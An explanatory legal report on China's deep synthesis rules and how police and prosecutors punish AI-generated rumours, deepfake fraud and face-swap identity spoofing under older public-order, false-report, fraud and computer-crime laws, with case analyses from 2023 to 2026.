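# How Chinese police and prosecutors enforce the deep synthesis rules against deepfakes and AI fake news

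## What do the deep synthesis rules forbid, and which laws carry the punishment?

China's deep synthesis provisions are national rules for text, images, audio and video that people generate or edit with deep learning and similar AI techniques, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis". They cover both ordinary chatbot writing and deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, videos or voices of a person or event. Among other things, the provisions ban using these tools to make or spread fake news. They took effect on 10 January 2023. Since then, Chinese police have punished people for AI-made rumours, starting with a man in Gansu province who used ChatGPT to write about a train crash that never happened, and courts have convicted fraudsters who used deepfakes.

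Almost all of the punishment comes from older, more general laws on public order, false reports and fraud, rather than from the deep synthesis provisions themselves. Most of what outsiders know about individual cases comes from the authorities that brought them, which chose what to publish. The legal texts are a more reliable starting point because anyone can read them, but they show only what officials are allowed to do.

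### What the provisions require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the provisions on 25 November 2022 jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022), lists the 25 articles as a departmental rule. Departmental rules rank below both statutes passed by the national legislature and administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet.

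The rules cover news stories written by a chatbot as well as faked videos. Article 23 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in AGORA's English translation, includes question-and-answer dialogue and the generation of written passages alongside synthetic speech, face-swapping and virtual scenes. The article also separates providers, who offer a deep synthesis service, from users, who make, copy, publish or pass on information with one.

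Article 6, the central ban, forbids anyone to use a deep synthesis service to produce or spread information that laws or administrative regulations already prohibit, or to engage in prohibited activities such as disturbing economic or social order or harming the nation's image. Providers and users must also not make or spread "fake news information", which the provisions do not define. The public draft of January 2022, translated by Creemers (2022) in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, used the broader term "false information". The change probably matters less than it seems, because police do not need Article 6 to punish a rumour.

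Most of the other duties fall on providers. Under Article 9, they must verify users' real identities, for instance by phone or identity card number, and refuse publishing functions to anyone unverified. Article 10 requires them to review both what users type in and what the system produces, keep logs, and report illegal content. They must also act against the user, with anything from a warning to closing the account. If they find that someone has used their service to spread false information, they must refute the rumour, keep the records and tell the CAC and other departments under Article 11. A post made with a compliant Chinese service should therefore be traceable to a named person, which helps investigators whichever law applies.

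A provider whose tool edits faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent (Article 14). Providers must also attach a technical mark that does not interfere with use (Article 16), and must conspicuously label content such as a cloned voice, a face swap or a realistic scene if it might mislead the public (Article 17). No one may use technical means to delete, alter or hide those labels (Article 18).

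### Article 22 has no penalty of its own

Article 22 leaves punishment to other laws and sets no fine, detention or prison term of its own. Providers and their technical supporters who break the rules are punished under "relevant laws and administrative regulations", and more heavily if the consequences are serious. Violations of public order go to the police, and crimes go to the criminal justice system.

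The sentence on "relevant laws" does not mention users, so a user who breaches Article 6 can be punished only if the conduct also breaks another law.

The final rules dropped a fine that had been in the draft. In Creemers' translation, Article 22 of the draft let the CAC and its provincial offices fine violators 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if no higher law set a penalty and either the violator refused to correct the problem or the circumstances were grave. That fine did not apply to Article 6, so neither published version had its own fine for AI fake news.

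The three ministries could have kept a fine in the deep synthesis rules, but they could not have added detention. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), only a statute from the national legislature can create an administrative penalty that restricts personal freedom. A departmental rule may fill in details within the limits of existing laws and regulations. Where none exist, it may create penalties such as warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit set by the State Council. The ministries could not have created a crime either, because Article 3 of the Criminal Law, in the older translation on Refworld, allows a conviction only for an act that the law explicitly makes a crime.

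So when a police notice mentions the deep synthesis provisions and a detention together, the detention has to rest on something else.

### The laws that do the punishing

Police usually punish conduct short of a crime under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which lets them impose administrative penalties without a trial. The current version, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国治安管理处罚法* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026; conduct from 2023 to 2025 fell under the earlier version. Crimes are punished under the Criminal Law. Its offence closest to AI rumours is Article 291-1(2), on false reports. The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau quoted that provision in full when it published ten AI rumour cases on 24 November 2026, in Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026). The wording on fraud below follows China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*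 (2020), and the wording on picking quarrels follows an older translation, China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015).

| Article | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Public Security Administration Punishments Law, Art. 29 | Deliberately disturbing public order by spreading rumours or falsely reporting dangers, epidemics, disasters or police matters | 5 to 10 days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in minor cases, up to 5 days or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
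| Same law, Art. 30 | Picking quarrels and provoking trouble, below the criminal level | 5 to 10 days or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in more serious cases, 10 to 15 days, with an optional fine of up to 2,000 yuan |
| Same law, Art. 58 | Fraud below the criminal level | 5 to 10 days or a fine of up to 2,000 yuan; in more serious cases, 10 to 15 days, with an optional fine of up to 3,000 yuan |
| Criminal Law, Art. 291-1(2) | Inventing a danger, epidemic, disaster or police matter and spreading it online or in other media, or knowingly spreading such a report, so as to seriously disturb social order | Up to 3 years in prison, or a lighter sentence of short-term custody or supervision; 3 to 7 years for serious consequences |
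| Criminal Law, Art. 293 | Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | Up to 5 years for the basic offence, or short-term custody or supervision |
| Criminal Law, Art. 266 | Obtaining property by fraud | Up to 3 years where the amount is relatively large; 3 to 10 years where it is large; 10 years to life where it is especially large |

None of these offences requires AI, so a person who writes a false earthquake report without it faces the same articles and penalty ranges as one who has a chatbot write it.

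The text of Article 293 is mostly about beatings, harassment and similar acts. Prosecutors can also apply it to people who spread fabricated information online and cause serious public disorder, because of a 2013 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate.

Article 291-1(2) was controversial when it was new. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that reliable and transparent official information is a better answer to bad information during a disaster, and that the ban would deprive ordinary people of their right to know about major events and threaten journalists and activists. As a safeguard, the article covers only people who invent a report or know it is false, which excludes honest mistakes. But the authority whose handling of a disaster is in question may also be the one saying what is false, and the article does not define "seriously" disturbing social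 order, so much depends on how police and prosecutors interpret that word.

### From a post to a penalty

The police control the administrative process. They summon the poster and may question him for up to eight hours, or up to 24 if the case is complex and could lead to detention. They cannot punish him on a confession alone. Before deciding, they must tell him the proposed penalty and the grounds for it, and hear his defence. The county-level police then decide the penalty, though a local police station can impose a warning or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, but nothing heavier. The case should take no more than 30 days, with at most two extensions of 30 days each.

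No prosecutor or judge takes part in that decision, though the person can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue afterwards. The law entitles anyone facing a fine of 4,000 yuan or more to a hearing beforehand. Police may also grant a hearing in a complex or high-profile case, but an adult facing ten days' detention for a rumour has no right to one.

If the conduct looks like a crime, police must handle it as a criminal case and may not substitute an administrative penalty for a criminal one. Police also investigate rumour crimes, so the case can stay within one bureau. Under the Criminal Procedure Law, they open a criminal case and may hold the suspect in criminal detention or release him on bail. To keep him in custody, they must ask the procuratorate, the Chinese prosecution service, to approve his arrest. They normally have three days to ask, though this can extend to 30 days for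 suspects in serial, gang or cross-regional crimes, and prosecutors then have seven days to answer. "Arrest" is therefore a later and more serious step than detention. When the investigation ends, the procuratorate decides whether to indict, and a court tries the case. Wei (2026) reported in *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* that the legislature's autumn 2026 agenda included a proposal to amend the Criminal Procedure Law, so some of these rules may change.

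English-language reports often say only that police "detained" someone, which could mean administrative or criminal detention. Administrative detention is the punishment itself and ends within days. Criminal detention is a compulsory measure that restrains a suspect before any conviction, and it may lead to years in prison or to no charge at all.

### A flood that never happened

In a hypothetical case, a man who wants followers uses a video generator to make a clip of a river flooding a real, named town. No such flood happened, and he posts the clip without a label.

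He has probably breached Article 6 of the deep synthesis provisions if the clip counts as news. If he cropped out a label, he has also breached Article 18, and if the tool never added one, its provider may have breached Article 17. The provisions themselves set no punishment for him.

Article 29 applies to him first, because he has falsely reported a disaster. If a few hundred people see the clip and he deletes it within the hour, it looks like a minor case for a fine or a few days' detention, and undoing the harm himself is a ground for leniency. Detention of 5 to 10 days is more likely if frightened residents jam the emergency lines. If the clip spreads across the province, families flee and rescue teams set out, prosecutors could argue that he seriously disturbed social order, which carries up to three years in prison under Article 291-1(2). He could face three to seven years if someone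 died in the rush to leave. If he had also added a payment code for "flood victims" and kept the money, he would face fraud too, under Article 58 or Article 266 depending on the sum.

The police ministry's November 2026 list includes a similar real case. According to the notice carried by Xinhua, a user surnamed Wu made an AI video of a Guangzhou night market under water almost as high as the power lines, and police took criminal compulsory measures against him. Another user on the list invented a norovirus outbreak and school closures in four provinces. Article 291-1(2) also covers epidemics, yet that user received only an administrative penalty. The notice describes public panic in both cases and wide circulation of the flood video, but it gives no view counts or other figures, so a reader cannot tell what threshold police used for criminal measures. The bureau's legal explanation quotes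 Article 29 and Article 291-1(2) but omits the deep synthesis provisions.

Which law applies depends largely on what the false story says. Suppose the same man has a chatbot write that a named carmaker has gone bankrupt and locked out its workers. Article 291-1(2) does not apply, however widely the story spreads, because a bankruptcy is not a danger, an epidemic, a disaster or a police matter. Fraud does not apply either, because he obtained no property. (If he demanded money from the carmaker to take the story down, that would be extortion under Article 274.) Article 29 might still apply, since it covers rumours in general, but police would have to show that he deliberately disturbed public order, which is harder when the damage falls on one firm. The more natural charge is damaging a business's reputation, a separate crime under Article 221 with a maximum sentence of two years. Prosecutors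 could also use Article 293 if they can point to serious public disorder, and of these offences it depends least on the subject of the lie.

### Labelling rules and the planned cybercrime law

Zhang (2026) reported in *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* that the CAC, the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued measures for labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025. The measures require users who publish AI-made content to declare it, so the man with the flood video now breaches a labelling duty of his own. Like the deep synthesis provisions, the measures leave the punishment to other laws and rules.

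The planned cybercrime law would change much more. The police ministry released a 68-article draft on 31 January 2026 and took comments until 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). Article 28 of the draft (full text in NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, 2026) would ban disrupting "network order" by publishing false information, even if the falsehood didn't concern a disaster or anything similar. It would clearly cover the carmaker story. Someone who earned nothing from the post could still be fined up to 500,000 yuan, compared with 1,000 yuan under Article 29 today, and in serious cases could also be detained for up to 15 days. AI services would have to detect and block rumour-making by their users, and online platforms would have to find unlabelled AI content and label or remove it. Companies that failed to do so could be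 fined up to 5 million yuan.

The cybercrime bill is not yet law. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page that tracks the bill, listed it in February 2026 as planned and not yet enacted, and in July the police ministry still described it as work in progress. The bill was not on the list for the legislature's August session, reported in People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), or on the list for the following session, announced on 30 October.

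## How have police punished AI-made fake news since 2023?

The first publicly known detention over a ChatGPT-written news story came in May 2023, in the north-western province of Gansu.

### The Gansu train crash

On 25 April 2023, internet police in Pingliang, a city in Gansu province, found an article falsely claiming that a train had killed nine road workers. More than 20 accounts had posted the story on Baijiahao, the search company Baidu's blogging platform. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Man Uses ChatGPT To Create Fake News, Arrested* (2023), other versions set the accident in different Gansu cities, including Lanzhou and Longnan. The posts drew about 15,000 views in total.

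Police traced the accounts to a media company run by a man surnamed Hong. About ten days later they searched his home and computer, and they detained him on 5 May. SCMP's *China detains man for allegedly generating fake train crash news* reports that he confessed to feeding ChatGPT elements of popular news stories from past years and having it write several versions of one story. The rewriting got him past Baijiahao's check for duplicate articles, so he could publish from many accounts at once. Police did not disclose how much money he made from the clicks or explain how he had reached ChatGPT, which is blocked in China.

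News reports differ on the number of accounts and the company's location. CGTN's *China makes first arrest of man using ChatGPT* (2023) reports 21 accounts and a company registered in Shenzhen. Cao and Woo of Reuters reported 25 accounts, and The China Project's *China makes first ChatGPT-related arrest for fake news* places the company in nearby Dongguan. Sixth Tone described Hong as coming from Dongguan, so he may have registered the company in Shenzhen and run it from Dongguan.

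CGTN also reported that Hong had been "arrested and charged", which is probably too strong. Police announced the case on 7 May, two days after detaining him, and said they were still investigating. *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023) noted that the police report used the phrase "criminal coercive measures", which is another translation of criminal compulsory measures and does not mean a formal charge.

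Police suspected Hong of picking quarrels and provoking trouble, a broader offence than false reports, though a fatal train crash could arguably have counted as a disaster under the narrower one. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, told The China Project that the charge is less vague than its reputation suggests. He said it requires one of four conditions, and the relevant one here is a disturbance in a public place, a term Chinese officials often take to include the internet. A court would still have had to decide whether 15,000 views of a false story amounted to serious disorder. The outcome of the case is not publicly known.

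### Did the deep synthesis rules make a difference?

Police presented Hong's detention as the first since the deep synthesis provisions took effect, and Hamilton called it one of the first enforcement actions under them. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who founded China Law Translate, thought the technology mattered much less. He told The China Project that if Hong had made up the story without AI, "the results would be the same". In his view, AI had made such content cheaper to produce, but it had always been illegal.

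The law supports Daum's view, since the suspected offence already existed before the provisions. The new duties on providers do not seem to have helped police either, because police found Hong through his Baidu accounts, and ChatGPT was a foreign service with no Chinese real-name registration. The provisions did clearly add publicity, and Daum himself said the AI angle might help draw attention to the new rules.

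AI did reduce the work involved. Clarke pointed out that Hong could have rewritten the story a hundred times himself or hired people to do it, but that would have taken time or money. Easier rewriting gives regulators a reason to worry about the tool, even if the punishment doesn't depend on whether someone used it.

In July 2026 the police ministry published 25 rumour cases from the flood season, some involving AI and some not, which test Daum's claim better than a single case can. According to 金羊网's *公安部网安局通报刑事拘留4人、行政处罚23人* (2026), police put four people in criminal detention. Two had used software to make special-effects videos, one of a flash flood in a village and the other of a flooded night market. The third had taken pictures from the internet and written about a swimming accident at a beach, and the fourth had passed off flood footage from earlier years as new. Police did not mention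 AI in any of these four cases. They did mention it for a user who generated a video of a flooded distillery and for another who reworked old typhoon footage, and both received only administrative penalties.

That strongly supports Daum, at least in cases about floods. Local practice may matter more than the tool used, since all four people in criminal detention were from Guangdong province, three of them from Guangzhou.

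The night-market video also gives reason to be cautious about the label "AI". In July the ministry called it a special-effects video. In August China's joint rumour-refuting platform, citing Guangdong police, reported that the poster had edited together real photographs and flood footage. By November the ministry had included it in a list of AI rumours. Li and Zhang (2026), in *广州花都夜市遭暴雨水浸？假的！*, described it as confirmed AI output. An editing app with AI functions might explain all three descriptions. But the poster was in criminal detention months before police publicly called the video AI-made, and it is unclear what police count as an AI rumour.

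Labels are the one area where the newer rules may help police. In February 2026, a video spread of a delivery rider putting spilled noodles back into their box. The video's creator had generated the whole scene with AI and labelled it as AI-generated. A user surnamed Liu cropped off the label and reposted the video, according to the news site 环球网, and Shanghai police put Liu in administrative detention. They also fined two people who commented that they had done the same as the rider.

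AI labels are probably useful to police mainly as evidence. Someone who crops one off can hardly claim to have thought the scene was real, so it is easier to show that the person spread the rumour deliberately, as Article 29 of the public security law requires.

Most action over missing AI labels happens outside the police system. TechNode (2026) reported in February that internet regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 pieces of content in a campaign against unlabelled AI material.

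### The cases of 2026

Police investigated over 170 AI rumour cases in the first half of 2026 and dealt with more than 190 people, according to Jiang Guoli, head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, quoted in Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). That is just over one person per case, so most cases probably involved individuals acting alone. The count does not separate criminal cases from administrative ones.

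The number is also small for a country of China's size. The trade news service Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that by late March, Shanghai police alone had investigated 50 cases of rumours about companies, whether or not AI was involved.

Police also publish sets of typical cases. They choose these cases to instruct and warn, so the sets show what police consider worth punishing but not how often they punish it.

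| Published in 2026 | Subject | Cases | Made with AI | Criminal measures | Administrative penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June, Shanxi province | AI rumours | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 13 July, ministry | Floods and other disasters | 25 | At least 2 | 4 | 21 |
| 10 August, ministry | Floods and typhoons | 15 | Several | 0 | 15 |
| 18 August, ministry | Companies | 14 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| 24 November, ministry | AI rumours | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

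The rows cannot be added up because the sets overlap. The night-market video is in two of them, and a livestream seller surnamed Xing seems to be as well. In June, Shanxi police said that Xing had sold goods using an AI likeness of Cheng Li-wun, chair of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, during her visit to the mainland. The ministry's November list includes a seller with the same surname and conduct, but identifies the person imitated only as "a public figure".

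Most of the Shanxi cases, which 千龙网's *利用AI工具造谣传谣 5起典型案例公布* (2026) carried in full, involve accidents and fires. A factory employee invented an explosion involving his own company. Another user, surnamed Tian, saw a headline in an app, pasted the link into an AI writing tool and published the resulting story about a lorry crash that killed three people. Hong did something very similar in 2023, but Tian received only an administrative penalty. The difference may be that Hong ran a company and posted from more than 20 accounts. Police may also have been harsher with him because his was the first case of its kind.

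Some of the August flood rumours looked like official announcements. A 37-year-old man in Shenzhen altered local typhoon safety notices with AI, and a user in Qingyuan invented school and workplace closures, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). People act on such notices, so they could do more practical harm than a dramatic video. Police still imposed only administrative penalties in all 15 cases.

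Police nearly always say the offenders wanted attention, followers and traffic. They gave this motive in eight of the ten November cases. In the other two, Xing wanted viewers for a sales stream, and a fan forged a performer's social media post out of frustration.

People who post AI-made fake news often earn little from it. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, China Daily, 2026) describes a woman surnamed Dong, in Sichuan province, who earned 15 yuan (about two dollars) from nearly a year of AI-written posts. She had asked Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for a true and verifiable story of everyday bravery with a sensational headline. It generated a false story about a drunk man attacking people with a knife in Shehong county, which she posted.

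Police said Dong had believed that AI-generated content was truthful, but they punished her for publishing it recklessly. That is hard to reconcile with Article 29, because not caring whether a story is true is different from knowing that it is false, and Dong had at least asked for a true one. Perhaps the police reasoned that someone who mass-produces shocking stories does not care whether they are true.

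### Why three of the November cases became criminal

Police took criminal compulsory measures in three of the ten cases published on 24 November. One concerned a video of a glass bridge collapsing at Zhangjiajie, a tourist area in Hunan province, and another concerned the flooded night market. In the third, a man surnamed Han made images and videos of himself in police uniform, with police vehicles behind him.

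The seven milder cases included fake news about a smuggling bust supposedly worth 4.6 billion yuan, a swapped university entrance exam paper, a production line for toxic artificial rice, school uniforms containing plastic, and the norovirus outbreak.

The bridge case is the best documented, because the ministry had already described it in June, in a text carried by 视界网's *网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026). The video, which a user surnamed Ma had generated with AI, appeared on 26 April, shortly before the May holiday. It showed the bridge breaking and tourists falling, with a caption advising people to stay at home. Some tourists panicked, and many people phoned the site to ask whether the bridge had collapsed.

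Four weeks later a user surnamed Zhu published an AI-written article claiming that a lift at Zhangjiajie had broken down and trapped visitors a hundred metres up for an hour. Police put Zhu in administrative detention.

The two cases involved the same kind of tool, the same motive and the same tourist area, so the difference probably lies in the effect. Ma's video showed people falling from the bridge, appeared just before a holiday and led to a wave of phone calls. Police said only that Zhu's article had attracted attention and made the public worry about safety. This explanation fits the legal test of serious disturbance to social order.

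The other cases fit this pattern less well. Like the norovirus story, the toxic rice video was handled as an administrative case even though it caused public panic, according to Xinhua's copy of the notice. The use of video does not seem to determine how a case is handled either, since the rice and school uniform rumours were both videos.

Han's case differs from the others. Police accused him of misleading users and disturbing public order but did not mention panic, and a man posing in uniform is not obviously the kind of false report that Article 291-1(2) covers. Police may suspect him of another offence that they did not name. They may also be stricter about fakes that impersonate police.

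All three cases may still end without a conviction. The ministry described Ma's status in the same words in June and November and mentioned no indictment either time.

### Rumours about companies

Only two of the 14 men in the August company cases had used AI to make anything, according to the ministry bureau's full notice, although Xinhua mentioned AI in the headline of its report, *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Both had generated fake car crashes, and one had also made a fake video about the head of a company. They received administrative penalties.

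The only person to face criminal measures was a 44-year-old man in Shanghai surnamed Chi. Police said he accused one company of organising smears against its competitors and claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-made. They treated the claim about the video as a rumour, and did not accuse him of making a fake video himself. A man in Yangzhou made the same claim about a drifting video and also invented an accident in which a self-driving car hit a street cleaner, but he received only an administrative penalty. The notice does not explain why the two men were treated differently.

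The 14 men were aged 26 to 44. Police said that ten wanted attention and followers and that four were venting personal feelings. Most of the rumours were about cars, especially crashes and failures of self-driving systems.

These penalties have a weaker legal basis than penalties for faking a flood. Police cited Article 29, which covers public order, but in all 14 cases they wrote that the men had disturbed "order in cyberspace", a phrase close to "network order" in the draft cybercrime law. Police are thus already using the existing article to punish something like the broader offence that the draft would create.

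### Rumour-writing as a business

The largest published case began in early 2026, when several carmakers complained to Shanghai police about a stream of false articles claiming that sales had collapsed, batteries were dangerous or people had died in accidents. Police traced the articles to two people, surnamed Liang and Guo, and caught them in March.

The two collected controversial topics about carmakers and used AI tools to rewrite existing articles to pass as original. Platforms paid rewards for original writing, but only to new users, so the pair illegally obtained about 4,000 accounts and dropped each one when its rewards declined, 环球网 reported. They posted in bulk between one and six in the morning, when moderation was weaker. With five computers and three virtual servers, they could produce more than 100 articles in five minutes, according to Internet Info Agency, and the posts drew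 80 million views.

By the time police stopped them, the pair had published over 700,000 posts and earned a little over 80,000 yuan, about a tenth of a yuan per post.

Hong had used much the same method in 2023, but police suspected Liang and Guo of a different crime, illegal business operations. The police cited a judicial interpretation that covers people who disrupt the market by providing, for profit, paid online publishing services for information they know to be false. For an individual, the criminal threshold is 50,000 yuan in business or 20,000 yuan in illegal gains.

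The pair's income is well above that, but two other parts of the charge look open to argument. Their money came from platform rewards, not from clients, so a defence lawyer could say they never sold a publishing service. Police also said the pair knew they could not guarantee that what the AI wrote was true, which is weaker than knowing it was false. Police took criminal compulsory measures against both. In April 2026 the investigation was still open, and police were looking into upstream companies that might have been involved.

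Other organised operations have led to criminal cases. Police in Xi'an caught 14 people from three agencies that ran large numbers of social media accounts and had mass-posted AI-made videos and articles about the electronics and car company Xiaomi. They criminally detained four of the 14 (Yu and Xu, 2026, *西安警方打掉AI造谣团伙*). A year earlier, Shanghai police took criminal measures against eight people over AI-rewritten rumours about a tea-drinks company, whose daily sales had fallen by more than 20% at shops in some areas (Xinmin Evening News, 2025).

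The charge is simpler when a poster demands money directly. Police suspect a Shanghai blogger surnamed Wang of extorting a technology firm that had just raised funding. Wang published more than ten AI-written articles about the firm, asked for 300,000 yuan to take them down, and later asked for a "consulting" fee of 2 million yuan, according to 凤凰网's *自媒体博主利用AI生成不实文章敲诈企业230万元被抓* (2026).

But a profit motive and a large audience do not always lead to a criminal case. In January 2025, Guangzhou police announced that a user had published more than 230 posts attacking one company over about a year, many of them rewritten with AI. Yangcheng Evening News reported that the posts had 3.4 million reads and seriously damaged the company's reputation. A police officer said the user mainly wanted to earn money from traffic. The police imposed only an administrative penalty. They did not publish the user's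 earnings, which may have been too low for the charge that Liang and Guo face.

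## How are deepfake fraud and face-swapping prosecuted?

Chinese criminal law has no separate offence of making or using a deepfake. Prosecutors charge the resulting offence, such as fraud, theft, trading in personal information or selling obscene material. Zang Tiewei, spokesman for the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, defended this approach in June 2023. According to Global Times' *China’s legislature to enhance law enforcement against 'deepfake' scam* (2023), he said AI-driven fraud was fundamentally no different from older kinds and existing law gave ample support for fighting it.

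Fraud means deceiving a victim into handing over property. A face-swap makes the deception more lifelike but doesn't change the offence, as the Beijing lawyer Meng Bo (2026) explains in *当“孙子”的脸可以伪造*. The sentence depends mainly on the amount taken. Under the general rules, a fraud is "relatively large" from 3,000 to 10,000 yuan, "large" from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan and "especially large" from 500,000 yuan, with provincial courts and prosecutors setting the exact starting points for the first two levels within those ranges. For telecom and online fraud, a 2016 opinion sets the thresholds at 3,000, 30,000 and 500,000 yuan nationwide. It also lets courts add up frauds committed within two years, so several small frauds can together amount to a crime.

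### Fake video calls

News reports often use "AI face-swap fraud" to describe two different crimes. In one, the offender uses a deepfake to persuade someone to send money. In the other, the offender uses a deepfake to pass an automated identity check, and the person whose face was copied may not notice anything until later.

The best-known fake video call took place on 20 April 2023. A company representative surnamed Guo, from Fuzhou in Fujian province, answered a WeChat call from someone who looked and sounded like a friend. The caller wanted to pass a 4.3 million yuan bidding deposit through Guo's company account, and sent a screenshot as proof that he had already transferred the money to Guo. Guo sent on 4.3 million yuan in two payments without checking that the money had arrived. According to i21st.cn, he later said he had let his guard down because he had confirmed the face and voice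 on video. The fake receipt also helped deceive him, and producing it probably didn't require AI.

Police in Fuzhou and in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, got the bank to stop about 3.37 million yuan. The other 931,600 yuan had already been transferred elsewhere. Yicai Global's *China Uncovers Country's Largest AI Face-Swap Scam for Nearly USD610,000* (2023) called nearly 1 million yuan unrecoverable, but a day later China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023) reported that police were still trying to recover it.

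No arrest or charge in Guo's case is publicly known. A fraud of that size would carry a prison sentence of ten years to life. The public evidence that the call was a deepfake is only Guo's memory of it and what the police have said.

The case caused so much alarm that a June 2023 Chinese newspaper report, *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了*, called talk of a nationwide outbreak of AI fraud untrue. Some broadly similar scams have reached prosecutors. In June 2024, the procuratorate in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, prosecuted a ring that used AI-made images to pose as overseas Chinese students on dating platforms, according to the AI Incident Database's *China Targets AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scandals with New Crackdowns*. The ring took over 1 million yuan from its victims.

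### What the national figures count

In August 2023 the police ministry announced that a campaign against face-swap fraud had solved 79 cases and led to 515 arrests, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023). Global Times' *Chinese police close 36,000 personal information violation cases in 3 yrs* (2023) correctly called the 515 people "criminal suspects", since they had not been convicted. The ministry did not say how many of them prosecutors had charged.

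The ministry gave the figure at a briefing on personal-information crime, so it may combine fake video calls with identity-check cases. It averages six or seven suspects per case, compared with just over one in the AI rumour cases of 2026, so groups seem to commit most deepfake fraud.

Meng cites media reports of a later ministry count of more than 300 solved face-swap fraud cases, involving over 500 million yuan, by September 2026. He gives no starting date, so the count cannot be compared with the earlier figure of 79. The figures imply an average of about 1.7 million yuan per case, far more than the sums in the convictions described below. If the figures are right, those convictions are not typical of the cases police are solving.

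The Supreme People's Procuratorate reported that prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases related to "data security breaches" (Dang, 2026, *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*). That category is much wider than deepfakes. Neither figure shows how many people courts have convicted of deepfake fraud.

### Getting past an identity check

Banks, online platforms and government apps often confirm a user's identity by comparing a live face with a photo on record. Offenders buy other people's photos and personal details, then use AI to animate the photos to pass the check. They can then open accounts in someone else's name or take over existing ones. In one case from April 2023, a suspect got into a business owner's account on a government app and downloaded her company's electronic licence.

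| Case | Use of the fake faces | Scale | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing, 2024 | Entering accounts on a financial platform | 23 victims, 15,996 yuan | Unclear | Four and a half years in prison |
| Jiaozhou, 2026 | Registering accounts for sale | Over 80,000 accounts, over 600,000 yuan | Infringing citizens' personal information, according to police | 14 suspects, case sent to prosecutors |
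| Changsha, 2026 | Draining bank accounts | 3 victims, over 50,000 yuan | Unclear | One year and ten months in prison, 3,000 yuan fine |
| Huangpu, Shanghai, 2026 | Verifying accounts for customers and for resale | 230 accounts for one man, over 160 for the other | Illegally controlling a computer system | Ten and eight months, both suspended for a year; fines of 4,000 and 3,000 yuan |

The reasoning behind the charge is clearest in the Huangpu case, described in 上观新闻's *90元一次！“AI换脸”骗过人脸识别，两男子代证实名认证获刑* (2026). Two men surnamed Wang found software that could fool a platform's face check, and they advertised a verification service at 90 to 100 yuan a time. Police sent the case to prosecutors as one of illegally obtaining computer data. The prosecutors changed the charge because they regarded tricking the verification system into passing a false face as a form of illegal control. The men had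 not broken in and taken existing data.

The court agreed. The prosecution had the platform's records, an audit of the men's earnings and an expert opinion on the software. Both men confessed and handed back the money they had earned.

"Control" still seems too strong a word, because the men could make the system give a wrong answer but had no other power over it. A defence lawyer could have argued that deceiving a system is different from controlling it. Since both men accepted guilt, the court may never have heard that argument.

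A court in Shangyu, Zhejiang province, had already taken a similar view. In the case Meng describes, the defendants used moving faces to get past a check and buy up goods for resale. The court found the buyers and the people who supplied the technique guilty of illegally controlling a computer system, and those who sold the personal data guilty of infringing citizens' personal information. Meng adds that other cases have led to other computer-crime charges.

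Police in Jiaozhou, a city in Shandong province, focused their case on the personal data, although the conduct was similar to that in the Huangpu case. They arrested 14 people across four provinces and found more than 50,000 synthetic face videos, Xinhua reported in June 2026. Xinhua's headline called this face-swap "fraud", but the article does not identify anyone the group defrauded of money. Buyers used the accounts to advertise overseas gambling and pornography sites.

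The Jiaozhou figures are also hard to reconcile. Police said many of the accounts sold for 30 to 50 yuan each. At those prices, 80,000 accounts would have brought in at least 2.4 million yuan, four times the reported profit. Perhaps most sold in bulk for much less, or the profit figure was calculated after costs or covers only part of the group.

In Changsha, Hunan province, a student named Wu, who was about to graduate, bought access to a service that made moving faces and advertised for orders from fraud gangs. The gangs tricked people into giving up their personal details, Wu used the fake faces to reset payment passwords, and money launderers emptied the accounts. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the court took into account his voluntary surrender, his remorse and the compensation he had paid.

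CCTV did not name the offence, and the sentence imposed does not make it clear. Online fraud involving more than 50,000 yuan would normally carry three to ten years in prison. A court can go below that minimum when a defendant surrenders, which may fully explain the sentence. But the group took the money from the victims' accounts without their agreement, which looks more like theft than fraud.

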